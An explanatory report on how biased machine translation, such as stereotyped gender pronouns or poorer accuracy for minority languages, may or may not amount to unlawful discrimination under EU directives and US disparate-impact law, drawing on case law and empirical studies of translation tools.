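# When a biased machine translation counts as unlawful discrimination

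## How translation tools go wrong and what discrimination law asks

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. Some of this software only translates, like the translate buttons in browsers and social networks. Some consists of general language models, the systems behind chatbots, which translate on request. Hospitals, employers, shops and police forces use both. Discrimination law forbids unequal treatment because of certain characteristics, called protected grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin. It applies in certain areas of life, such as work or the sale of goods. Machine translation raises questions under this law when it refers to a female engineer as a man, adds an insult that wasn't in the original, or works less well for speakers of one language than for speakers of another.

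Courts have ruled on few of the questions that biased machine translation raises. Most of the relevant judgments concern other matters, such as a height rule for police recruits, pension schemes and identity checks at a lender, and lawyers apply them to software by analogy. The basic doctrines are well established, but how they apply to a translation is usually an informed guess.

### How a translation model chooses its words

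A modern translation model learns from a very large collection of text gathered by its developer. Much of this text is in pairs, each with a sentence in one language and a human translation in another. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the words that the human translators used. To translate a new sentence, the model repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next word, given the source sentence and the words already in place, and normally outputs one of the most likely. General language models learn from less neatly organized text, but they also generate text word by word, based on probabilities.

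A translation system picks up the pattern that engineers are men from the text it learns from, without anyone writing it in as a rule. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, illustrates the general mechanism with a case from the 1980s. A British medical school with more applicants than places developed a program to sort the applicants, using files from earlier admissions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who made the earlier selections had done the same.

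Translation adds its own difficulty because languages differ in what a speaker must state. Finnish and Turkish have a single pronoun where English has "he" and "she". The English phrase "the doctor" doesn't indicate sex, while German normally requires a choice between *Arzt* and *Ärztin*. When the source sentence doesn't give the person's sex, a human translator can ask, look elsewhere in the document or rephrase. Software that must output one version without further context uses whatever was most common in its training text, which can exaggerate the pattern. If seven in ten training sentences about engineers use "he", a model that always outputs the most likely pronoun will write "he" every time.

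Developers can avoid some of this guessing by having the tool show both versions, ask the user, or draw on the surrounding text. These options also matter legally, since a court may ask what alternatives existed.

### Three kinds of failure

Bad translations differ in ways that matter in law, though people tend to call them all "biased". The first kind is a skewed guess. For example, a Finnish reference letter praises a female engineer, using only her surname, and the English version calls her "he" throughout. A single "he" is a permissible translation of the gender-neutral Finnish pronoun. The problem is that the guesses keep leaning the same way, a pattern researchers have measured across lists of occupations.

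An offensive error is one that no competent translator would accept even once. For example, a tool might translate a neutral phrase for a Black visitor as a racial slur because its training text contained the slur in places where the neutral phrase would have fitted. Readers can recognize the error without statistics, and the harm is done the first time somebody reads it.

Lower accuracy for some languages or speakers is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose a hospital uses one tool to translate discharge instructions for all patients. The Spanish version is correct, but the Tigrinya version drops the "not" in "do not take with alcohol" because the developer had far less Tigrinya text to train on. The sentence doesn't mention any group, and the patient has no reason to suspect that other patients got a better translation. Speech recognition can fail in the same way for speakers with an unfamiliar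 accent.

### Scope and grounds: where European law applies at all

The first question in a European Union discrimination claim is whether the situation falls within the law's material scope, meaning the areas of life that the law covers. No single EU law covers all of these areas. There are four main directives, which are laws that each member state must write into its own national law and may go beyond.

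The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive, has the widest scope. It covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, vocational training, social protection (including healthcare), education, and publicly available goods and services, including housing. The European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), or Framework Directive, covers discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment, occupation and vocational training.

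Two further European Union directives cover sex discrimination. *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) applies to work: access to jobs, promotion, vocational training, working conditions, pay and occupational social security schemes. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) applies to goods and services available to the public, outside private and family life. It does not cover education or the content of media and advertising.

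This scheme treats similar bad translations in oddly different ways. If a primary school's translation tool produces an insult about a pupil's ethnic origin, the race directive applies, since it covers education. If the same tool calls a girl a boy in a letter home, neither directive on sex discrimination applies. A Muslim employee can rely on the Framework Directive if their employer's tool garbles a message into something demeaning about Muslims, but a Muslim customer of a shop that uses the same tool cannot. The customer would need a national law that goes further or facts that also support a claim of discrimination based on ethnic origin.

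In *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis (2021) call the lack of protection for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in goods and services a "massive gap". Lawyers have long complained of a "hierarchy" of grounds, in which some get more protection than others. The Commission proposed a directive to end this inequality in 2008, but the member states' governments had still not agreed on it when Gerards and Xenidis wrote.

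A claimant whose case falls within the directives' material scope must next tie the complaint to a protected ground. The directives do not list income or social background, so speakers of a regional working-class dialect have no claim over a tool that works badly for them unless the dialect also correlates with ethnic origin. The directives do not list language either, but Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does. Its list is longer and open-ended, and it binds member states when they implement EU law. Discrimination on a combination of grounds is also hard to challenge. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) notes that in *Parris* the EU's Court of Justice held that no "combined" discrimination on age and sexual orientation could exist where the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground alone.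 That ruling would make it difficult to bring a claim over a speech tool that fails mainly for older women, and only slightly for older people or for women in general.

### Disadvantage

To bring a successful discrimination claim over a mistranslation, the claimant has to show less favourable treatment or a particular disadvantage, and some translation errors fit these tests much more easily than others. Scholars of algorithmic bias use the term allocational harm when a system withholds a resource, an opportunity or a service of equal quality, and representational harm when the damage comes from how a group is portrayed or left out. Losing a job offer because of a mistranslated reference is an allocational harm, which courts know how to handle. If all the surgeons on a translated web page are men, the harm is representational, and it is much less clear that any particular person has suffered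 a disadvantage a court would recognise.

Poorer quality is an intermediate case. Weerts and colleagues think there is a case for saying that a customer has worse "access" to a service if she can use it but it works less well for people like her. They rely on *Maniero*, a dispute about scholarships, in which the Court of Justice treated access to education as part of what the race directive protects. The Advocate General, an adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court, read "access" broadly enough to include borrowing books and paying for living expenses. By the same reasoning, they suggest, a system that performs worse for a protected group could impair that group's access to goods and services. They concede that there is little case law in this area. The argument seems stronger for a hospital's Tigrinya instructions than for most products, since a patient who cannot rely on the instructions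 has arguably not received the same care.

### Direct or indirect

Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on grounds of a protected characteristic, than they treat, have treated or would treat another person, real or imaginary, in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the person responsible can justify it objectively. The textbook example, from the *Kalliri* case, is a rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall, which does not refer to sex but excludes far more women than men.

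The line between direct and indirect discrimination is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Dekker*, the Court held that refusing a woman because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy and sex are inseparable. But in *Jyske Finans*, a lender demanded extra proof of identity from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The Court did not accept that country of birth and ethnic origin are linked as closely. Weerts and colleagues conclude that nobody can confidently predict which stand-ins the Court will treat as inseparable from a protected ground.

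This uncertainty also applies to translation tools. A tool that outputs "he" for every engineer can be described as a neutral practice that happens to disadvantage women, which would be indirect discrimination. It can also be described as a system that assigns people a sex by stereotype and treats women as men, which sounds much more like direct discrimination. No court has chosen between these descriptions for a translation tool. Poor accuracy in a minority language looks more like indirect discrimination after *Jyske Finans*, since a language, like a birthplace, overlaps with ethnic origin without being the same thing. Some lawyers resist this move towards treating cases as indirect. Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General, wrote about workplace dress codes that neutrality is "false neutrality" when it predictably shuts identifiable minorities out of jobs, and that it should not get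 the more lenient treatment given to indirect discrimination.

Gerards and Xenidis expect courts to use indirect discrimination as a "refuge" when they cannot trace how a system reached its result. Whether a court treats a case as direct or indirect discrimination determines which justifications are available.

### Justification

The law allows direct discrimination only in a few specific cases, such as when a characteristic is a genuine requirement of the job. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the practice serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

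Suppose a clinic defends its translation tool by saying that it lets staff inform patients in forty languages within minutes. That is surely a legitimate aim, and the tool is a plausible way to achieve it. The next question would be whether the tool is necessary. If a less discriminatory alternative achieves the same aim, the clinic must use it, so a judge might ask why the clinic did not book an interpreter for dosage instructions, or at least have a speaker of the language check them. Beyond that rule, according to Weerts and colleagues, courts weigh the harm and the aim case by case, and past judgments are too few and too varied to predict the outcome of a new case.

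A deployer, the organisation that uses the tool, will probably also point to the tool's accuracy in tests. Some scholars believe that this sort of defence will succeed in most cases of indirect discrimination by machine learning. Weerts and colleagues are more sceptical of the evidence behind it. Test conditions may differ from those in which people later use the tool, and if the reference data carry the same bias as the training data, a high score partly measures how closely the tool reproduces that bias. An outsider without access to the data can hardly show either flaw.

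### Who must prove what

Under EU law, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. This is called a prima facie case. The defendant must then prove that no breach occurred. Statistics can support the presumption, but the claimant does not need them.

In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face recognition check in her university's online exams often failed, seemingly because of her dark skin. Weerts and colleagues recount that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered her experience together with research on the uneven performance of face recognition and, in an interim ruling, found a prima facie case of indirect race discrimination. The burden of proof then shifted to the university, and the outcome remained open. The same approach would suit a translation claim well, with one documented failure supported by published tests that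 show the same weakness across a group.

The larger obstacle is that people must first notice the error, and those who need a translation are the least able to check it. An applicant who cannot read German will not notice that the German version of her letter refers to her as a man. Under the Court's case law, a defendant's secrecy can help to shift the burden of proof, but this does not help someone who never suspects that anything went wrong.

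### Harassment

Harassment is a separate basis for liability and may fit offensive translation errors more naturally. The European Union's race directive defines it as unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin, with the "purpose or effect" of violating a person's dignity and of creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment. The Framework Directive and the directive on sex equality at work use nearly the same words for the grounds they cover. For goods and services, the Equal Rights Trust's *EU Directive 2004/113/EC (Equal treatment in the provision of goods and services)* (2004) lists harassment among the practices the directive prohibits.

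This definition helps claimants because the word "effect" means they need not show that anyone meant to offend, and because it contains no comparison with other people and no test of objective justification. Other parts of the definition make a claim harder to prove. The directives require both a violation of dignity and a hostile or degrading environment, and a single slur that the firm corrects within the hour may not create such an environment. It is also unsettled whether a sentence that no human wrote or approved is anybody's "conduct". On both points, a company that keeps the tool running after complaints is in a weaker position than one that has just learned of the error.

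### The American vocabulary

United States law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional unequal treatment because of a protected ground. Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect of a neutral practice, and it does not require proof of intent. Writers on algorithms often equate these concepts with direct and indirect discrimination in European law. The comparison is acceptable for disparate impact and indirect discrimination, but not for disparate treatment and direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues stress that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, while direct discrimination in EU law requires no moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases.

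In 2017, Amazon was developing a recruitment program that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess team", though the company says it never used the program. If an employer had used it in Europe, a court that considered those phrases inseparable from sex could have found direct discrimination, regardless of intent. An American claimant relying on disparate treatment would have had to show that the employer meant to disadvantage women. Developers of translation tools rarely intend to produce skewed pronouns or bad Tigrinya sentences, so most complaints about such outputs in the United States depend on disparate impact.

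*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the steps of a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The worker first shows a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that causes it. The employer then answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. This leaves the worker to find the alternative, whereas in Europe the defendant has to show that its means were necessary.

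The federal government has spent much of 2026 withdrawing from the disparate-impact doctrine. On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would accept almost any rational business purpose as a defence. The commission has since moved towards dropping the guidelines and sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

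Other agencies have made similar changes. In June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact under Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. But a person harmed by an unintended translation error can expect much less help from federal agencies than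 a few years ago.

### Why a bias score does not settle legality

Engineers who test translation tools usually report how often the tool picks the wrong gender or how far accuracy drops between two languages. No value of either measure marks the legal limit, and the first difficulty is deciding what to measure.

In a hypothetical country, nine in ten nurses are women, and a tool translates 1,000 sentences, each about a different nurse, from a language without gendered pronouns. If the tool always writes "she", it is right 900 times, and all 100 errors affect men. If it writes "she" at random in nine sentences out of ten, its output matches the workforce, but it misgenders about 90 of the 100 men and 90 of the 900 women. If it chooses "he" or "she" with equal probability, it misgenders about half of the men and half of the women, or about 500 people. The first method is fairest if fairness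 means total accuracy, the second if it means matching the workforce, and the third if it means equal error rates for men and women.

Computer scientists have formal versions of this disagreement. Demographic parity requires that a favourable prediction, such as an invitation to interview, be equally frequent in every group. Equalised odds requires that rates of false positives and false negatives be the same across groups. Equal calibration requires that a score of 0.7 mean a 70 per cent chance in every group. A system generally cannot satisfy all three when the underlying rates differ between groups. Weerts and colleagues argue that each requirement also carries a moral assumption that its users seldom state. Using equalised odds, for example, means treating the recorded facts as an acceptable baseline, even where past injustice produced them.

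The Court of Justice has not settled on one statistical test, and it rarely relies on statistics at all. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a two-year employment requirement, and the Court did not think these figures showed, on their face, that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men could meet it. In *Kalliri*, the Court found it sufficient that a height rule disadvantaged far more women than men, and it named no threshold.

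The size of a gap may matter less than whether it deepens an existing inequality. *YS v NK* concerned a cut to large pensions, which affected more men than women. The Advocate General thought this effect merely reflected men's still higher earnings, and that a measure needs less justification if it does not deepen an existing inequality. If courts follow this reasoning, they could treat two translation tools with identical scores differently because only one makes errors that reinforce an old stereotype about women's work.

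The quickest way for a developer to improve a score by equalising accuracy between Spanish and Tigrinya is to make the Spanish translations worse, which a court would be unlikely to accept. The Court has rejected this kind of levelling down in other settings. In *Cresco*, a dispute about religious holidays, it held that the employer had to extend the benefit to the workers who lacked it and could not simply withdraw it from those who had it.

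A score describes a tool, whereas a discrimination claim concerns a person in a particular situation. A badly skewed tool breaks no discrimination law while developers are only testing it or people use it outside the law's material scope, but a tool with excellent average scores can still produce a slur that degrades an employee in front of colleagues. Weerts and colleagues therefore hold that no single metric or threshold can stand for legal compliance, and that developers should ask why a given distribution of burdens is right in its context and who should bear the burden of inequality.

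In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell agree that European judges decide case by case, and they consider this flexibility intentional and valuable. But they worry that without a common standard, would-be discriminators can choose whichever fairness metric makes their own system look best. They propose a baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares outcomes between groups after accounting for factors that might legitimately explain a difference. Every court would then start from the same kind of evidence but still decide for itself what that evidence means.

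## Stereotyped gender in a public translation tool

The Turkish sentence *O bir doktor, o bir hemşire* means that one person is a doctor and another is a nurse. The pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a Turkish reader can't tell either person's sex from the sentence. In the late 2010s Google Translate, a free public tool, typically returned "He is a doctor, she is a nurse".

The model had to output an English pronoun for each job, and it used the one that appeared more often with that job in its training text. The translation therefore specifies two genders that the Turkish writer never gave, and both follow a stereotype. Whether anyone can complain about this under discrimination law depends largely on how it harms people and where they encounter it.

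### Measurements since 2018

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) ran an early large test in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into simple sentences like the Turkish one, in twelve languages that need not mark gender. In April 2018 they translated all the sentences into English with Google Translate. Across the twelve languages, 59 per cent of the translations had a male pronoun, 12 per cent a female one and 16 per cent a neutral one. They could not extract a pronoun from the rest. For Turkish the figures were 63, 3 and 19 per cent.

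Prates and colleagues counted the tool as biased only if it exaggerated the existing inequality in the labour market, not whenever it departed from an even split. They found that it did exaggerate it. Women held about 16 per cent of American jobs in architecture and engineering, but the tool gave them 2 per cent of the pronouns. Among healthcare practitioners and technicians, women held 75 per cent of the jobs and got 23 per cent of the pronouns. The tool preferred "he" across nearly all kinds of work, and nurses were an exception. The example of the doctor and the nurse is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that the tool simply sorted people into men's jobs and women's jobs.

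These figures are now out of date. In December 2018 Google began to show feminine and masculine versions side by side for some short Turkish sentences, so a user who types the doctor sentence alone may see both. This change does not help with longer texts, and newer systems still tend toward the same gender stereotypes.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, ran a similar experiment with Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They had fifteen systems translate 1,827 sentences about occupations into Spanish and French. The systems included Google Translate and the general language models GPT-5 (OpenAI) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic). All of them used masculine forms more often than Basque employment figures would justify. Women make up 96.5 per cent of housekeepers in the Basque Country, yet masculine forms for that job appeared about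 24 times as often as men's share of the job would predict. Nurse was the only occupation for which several models consistently used mostly feminine forms.

The models' gender choices seem to partly reflect who does which job. GPT-5's choices had a moderate correlation with the employment figures (0.49 for Spanish, where 1 would be a perfect match), while Claude Sonnet 4's had a weak one (0.19). Both models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. In Spanish, the masculine noun is the traditional form for a person of unknown sex, so part of the skew in Basque-to-Spanish translation may be grammatical convention. Current English has no such convention to explain "he is a doctor" in a translation from Turkish. This difference matters for the legal analysis later in the report.

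Convention explains even less when the source text gives the person's sex. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used English sentences in which a pronoun shows the person's sex, such as one that refers to a librarian as "she", and checked whether the Italian noun had the right gender. Llama 2, a general model from 2023, got the gender right for 81 per cent of the men and 23 per cent of the women. TowerInstruct, which other developers built from Llama 2 with extra training on translation, did better for women, at 52 per cent, but worse for men, at 73 per cent.

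Manna and colleagues also applied a stricter test. They swapped "he" for "she" in an otherwise identical sentence and gave credit only when both translations were right, to rule out lucky guesses. TowerInstruct passed in 37 per cent of cases and Llama 2 in 13 per cent. These are small models by today's standards, but the researchers found ChatGPT making the same kind of mistake in September 2025, when it used the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer the English called "she". *ConGA* (2026), a framework for labelling gender in English-to-Italian translations, also finds a male default in language models, and warns that biased translations could end up in the training text of later models.

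Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025), in *FairTranslate*, extended the question to people whom an English text calls "they". Their dataset has 2,418 pairs of English and French sentences about 62 occupations. Each French sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The inclusive version uses forms such as the pronoun *iel*, which combines *il* and *elle*. The researchers tested four open models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, and scored the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human reference translation. The average scores were 47 for masculine sentences, 44 for feminine ones and 38 for inclusive ones.

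When simply told to translate, no model used an inclusive form in more than 5 of the 806 sentences that called for one. When the researchers told the models to avoid gender bias and listed the French forms, the highest count rose to 86. These counts call for some caution because French inclusive writing has no settled standard, and many French writers also avoid *iel*. Jourdan and colleagues tried to allow for this with a dictionary of alternative forms that can also count as correct.

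### What it costs to correct the output

None of these counts measures whether a translation tool leaves anyone worse off. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, tried to find out by timing people as they corrected the output. The researchers had reviewed 105 earlier papers on gender in machine translation and found that only 24 used people to measure bias. Most of those 24 asked people to judge the output rather than studying them as users it might harm.

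The researchers took English sentences that force a translator to choose a gender in Italian, Spanish or German, and ran them through Google Translate. The sentences came from Wikipedia biographies and TED talks. Some gave the person's sex and others didn't, as when a speaker refers to herself as "I". Each comparison used 250 sentences. Two people edited each machine translation, one to make it refer to a woman and the other to a man. Any difference in effort between the two versions should therefore come from gender, not from the difficulty of the sentence.

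The 88 participants were 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students with upper-intermediate English. Each worked on about thirty sentences, half in each gender, and the researchers varied the order so that practice and fatigue would not favour one side. The participants did not know the study's purpose. The researchers asked them to edit lightly, fixing the gender and any essential error but leaving matters of taste alone. The editing software recorded the time, and the researchers calculated edits per hundred words.

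| Target language, text and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Edits per 100 words, feminine | Edits per 100 words, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biographies, sex given (professionals) | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Italian, talks, sex open (professionals) | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Italian, biographies, sex open (professionals) | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 16.5 | 5.5 |
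| Spanish, biographies, sex open (professionals) | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| German, biographies, sex open (professionals) | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| Italian, biographies, sex open (students) | 2 h 08 min | 29 min | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 08 min | 12.7 | 4.0 |

(The masculine edit rate for German follows from the averages in Savoldi and colleagues; the figure printed for it appears to be a slip.)

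On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long to correct and needed about three times as many edits. Out of 250 sentences, editors could leave 186 untouched when the person was a man and 29 when the person was a woman. The gap was smallest where the English gave the person's sex, but even there the feminine Italian took 36 per cent longer. The gap in edits was widest among the students. They changed almost nothing except the gendered words, so their figures probably come closest to the effect of gender by itself.

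The researchers also calculated what the difference costs. The three Italian jobs that professionals edited averaged 5,629 English words, and the full rate for translating into Italian was €0.09 a word. Under one common scheme, the editor of a machine translation earns 35 per cent of that rate (€0.0315 a word) if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per hundred words, and 40 per cent (€0.036) if it needs between 10 and 20. The masculine version needed 4.6 edits per hundred words, so editing it costs about €177. The feminine version needed 10.9, so editing it costs about €203. A customer who wants the text to refer to a woman therefore pays roughly €25 more, an increase of 14 per cent.

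The price difference in this example depends on where the price bands fall. At 10.9 edits, the feminine text is just above the threshold of 10, so a slightly better tool would remove the difference in price but leave most of the difference in work. Under another common scheme, a flat rate per word, both versions cost €177 and the translator does the extra work on the feminine one without extra pay.

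A defendant would point out that the study tested only one tool and that every sentence required a choice of gender, which is realistic for a biography or a CV but not for a recipe. A defendant would also point out that the time gap per person is small, since 79 minutes over 250 sentences is 19 seconds a sentence, or about three minutes for a ten-sentence biography. But the editors were mostly professionals who knew which gender to produce. An ordinary user with weak Italian might not notice the error, and would then send out a text that refers to her as a man.

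Savoldi and colleagues compared their results with standard automatic scores for the same sentences and found only a weak correlation (about −0.19) between the gap in scores and the gap in edits. A claimant who needs to show a disadvantage would probably do better to time real users than to cite a benchmark.

### Whether a free tool is a service

Suppose a civil engineer translates her English biography into Italian with a free public tool, and the Italian text refers to her as a man. The EU law most likely to help her is Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services. She would have to sue under the national law that implements it because, as Weerts and colleagues explain, a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties.

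The directive takes its idea of a service from the EU treaties, which refer to services "normally provided for remuneration". The engineer paid nothing, but the Court of Justice held in *Bond van Adverteerders*, a 1988 case about cable television, that the person who receives a service need not be the one who pays for it. Advertising income could therefore count as the remuneration, and perhaps income from selling a paid version to businesses could too. A model that a volunteer puts online without any income would be a harder case.

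The service must also be available to the public. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal analysis of generative AI output, argues that a company's chatbot typically meets this condition, but that a model only a select group can use may fall outside the directive unless the setting is employment. A translation tool that anyone can use looks much more like the chatbot. No court appears to have decided whether a free translation tool meets the condition, but this seems to be one of the easier steps in the engineer's claim.

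### What the exclusions remove

The directive's exceptions for media, advertising and education remove several likely cases. If a newspaper's website runs a profile of a surgeon through a translation tool and calls her "he", she cannot rely on the directive against the newspaper. The exceptions also cover a clinic's translated advertisement or a translated school worksheet in which all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women. Stereotypes about doctors and nurses arguably have the most influence in these settings, because readers see the professions as types and not as people they know.

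The exclusions probably do not protect the company that offers the tool. It performs a service on the user's own text and does not publish the result, and its business is neither journalism nor teaching. On this reading, the exclusions would not bar the engineer's claim against the company, even if a magazine later prints the faulty biography. The company could reply that a translation is "content", and the wording of the exclusions leaves some room for that argument.

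### Whether worse quality is a denial of access

The engineer got access to the translator, but she complains that it worked less well for her than it would have for a male colleague. The most uncertain step in her claim is whether the directive covers this.

The argument for coverage comes from Weerts and colleagues, who draw on *Maniero*, the scholarship dispute. They argue that a service that performs worse for a protected group gives that group less access to it. They apply this argument to face recognition, and think it could hold even where people don't need the service to reach something else, such as an exam or a bank account. They compare this to cars that manufacturers test only with male crash dummies, so that women who buy the same car face a higher risk of injury.

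Little case law supports this argument. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that even *Test-Achats*, the best-known judgment on the directive, offers no immediate analogy. In that case the Court struck down insurers' use of sex to calculate premiums. The insurers had deliberately charged women and men different prices, whereas a translation company offers everyone the same product. The claimant in *Maniero* lost, and that case concerned money without which a person might be unable to study at all, a more serious disadvantage than three minutes of extra editing.

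The directive's title gives the argument some further support, since it refers to equal treatment in the "access to and supply of" goods and services. "Supply" can naturally include how well a provider serves a customer once she has access. A restaurant that served women smaller portions for the same price would surely not escape liability by saying that they had access.

If unequal quality counts, the figures from Savoldi and colleagues are useful evidence. The tool gives the same masculine Italian to a man and a woman who type the same English sentence, and only the woman has to correct it. That fits indirect discrimination fairly well. The extra work is small for each user, but that may not defeat a claim. In *CHEZ*, a 2015 case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district in Bulgaria, the Court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or especially significant.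 It was interpreting the race directive, which defines indirect discrimination in nearly the same way as EU sex discrimination law.

The provider could try to justify the practice. Fast, free translation is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about necessity. Google's paired versions for short sentences suggest that a less discriminatory method exists, at least where a text mentions one person. The provider would have a better argument for a page that mentions twenty people, because showing every combination would be impractical, though it could perhaps ask the user about the main person's gender. Hacker and colleagues would not accept that biased output merely mirrors the world. In their view, where skewed output amounts to discrimination, a developer must at least make reasonable efforts to correct it, for instance by adding more varied training examples.

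### Stereotypes that no one has to repair

The position is different when someone types in the Turkish sentence out of curiosity and the translation makes the doctor a man. No one's biography needs correcting, and the doctor may not be a real person. Hacker and colleagues conclude that outputs like this usually fall outside discrimination law.

They divide harmful outputs by how the law can deal with them. Some outputs lead to a disadvantageous decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, and count as direct or indirect discrimination. Others are hostile enough to count as harassment. The remaining "hard cases", which fit neither description well, are inadequate representation, harmful stereotypes and misclassification. Inadequate representation shows up only over many outputs, as when a model nearly always makes the doctor a man, while a harmful stereotype can appear in a single sentence.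 Misclassification means putting a person into the wrong group.

They leave most stereotypes outside the law because of two judgments on what employers say in public. In *Feryn*, a company director announced that the firm would not hire "immigrants", and in a later Italian case a lawyer said on the radio that he would not employ gay people. The Court of Justice held that such statements could be direct discrimination even though no identified applicant had been turned away. But the statement must be public, have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, and be able to influence hiring decisively, at least in the eyes of the group concerned. "He is a doctor" from a translation tool has no link to anyone's hiring policy. It is also not an insult, so it is unlikely to be harassment.

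Hacker and colleagues see some merit in this result, because requiring a concrete disadvantage or a hostile environment also protects free expression. A law that penalised every stereotype would cover much ordinary speech. However, they do not regard the harm as trivial, and think repeated output of this kind can stigmatise a group over time.

Their view and the argument from unequal quality conflict less than they seem to, because the same "he" can raise either issue. In a sample sentence, it is a matter of representation, which the law mostly does not regulate. In the engineer's biography, it misclassifies a real person and gives her a worse service, for which she has an arguable claim. Hacker and colleagues themselves call the status of misclassification as direct discrimination "disputed" and treat harassment as possible. The engineer's strongest evidence would be the time she spent on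 corrections or the money she paid someone else to make them. The cultural effect of repeatedly translating doctors as men may be real, but it would not help her claim much.

### Ethical tests where the law is silent

The idea of representational harm applies most directly to the Turkish sentence. Regularly pairing men with medicine and women with nursing counts as a harm even if no user loses time or money, and the same is true when newspapers, advertisements or schools do it. Jourdan and colleagues give one reason to care about this harm. Social conditions produce the statistics about who does which job, and when a tool keeps repeating them, they can become expectations about who ought to do it, for example when young people choose careers. If that is right, the standard that Prates and colleagues used in 2018 was too lenient, because a tool that matched the labour market exactly would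 still pass on those expectations.

It is harder to say what the tool should do instead. Besides equal numbers and a match with the workforce, Hacker and colleagues mention random choice and a target that society has not yet reached. The idea of representational harm gives no basis for choosing among these. For Turkish into English, "they" is a fairly good solution because it keeps the gender open, and Prates and colleagues argued for preserving neutrality wherever the target language allows it. Spanish and Italian have no equally ordinary solution.

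*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes a more hopeful argument, that generative tools make their representational choices visible, so many people can test and contest them and developers can respond. This holds for picture generators, whose output everyone can see, but less so for translation, because the person relying on the tool often cannot read the language it writes in.

Allocational harm covers the extra time and money that Savoldi and colleagues measured, and ethics and law partly agree about it. The ethical concept is broader, because it requires only that somebody bears a burden unfairly, whereas discrimination law requires a disadvantaged group with a protected characteristic. Under the flat rate per word, the translator does the extra work unpaid. That translator may well be a man and has no obvious claim for sex discrimination. The unpaid work can also fall on a writer of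 either sex who deliberately uses feminine forms for people in general.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term hermeneutical injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). People suffer it when they cannot make sense of an important part of their experience, or explain it to others, because their society lacks the words for it. The injustice lies in this gap in the shared vocabulary, and there may be no one to blame for it. Fricker's main example is a woman in the 1970s who left her job because of a professor's advances, before the term "sexual harassment" was available to her.

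This test fits the engineer poorly. Italian has feminine forms for professions, she knows that she is a woman, and she can say exactly what went wrong. The test better fits someone who uses "they" in English and is called *il* in the French translation. Words such as *iel* exist, so the gap is not complete, but a widely used tool that almost never produces them makes it harder for them to become common and understood. Under the test, that effect is wrong even when the tool's output is correct by the standards of most French speakers. EU law offers little here, because the directive protects equality between women and men, and it is unsettled how far it covers non-binary people. A critic could answer that a translation tool has no duty to promote new words and that readers may find them confusing. That answer is more persuasive for a tool's default setting than when a user has asked for inclusive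 language and still does not get it.

A broader claim is that people have an interest in being represented in the language that others use about them. Hacker and colleagues, drawing on the legal theory of substantive equality, note that discrimination can harm people by misrecognising who they are, even when they lose no resources. On this view, a woman has a complaint when a text about "the engineers" uses only masculine nouns, even if every reader understands that women are included. The law has not adopted this view. Germany's highest civil court, for example, has held that a bank does not put women at a disadvantage by using the generic masculine in its forms.

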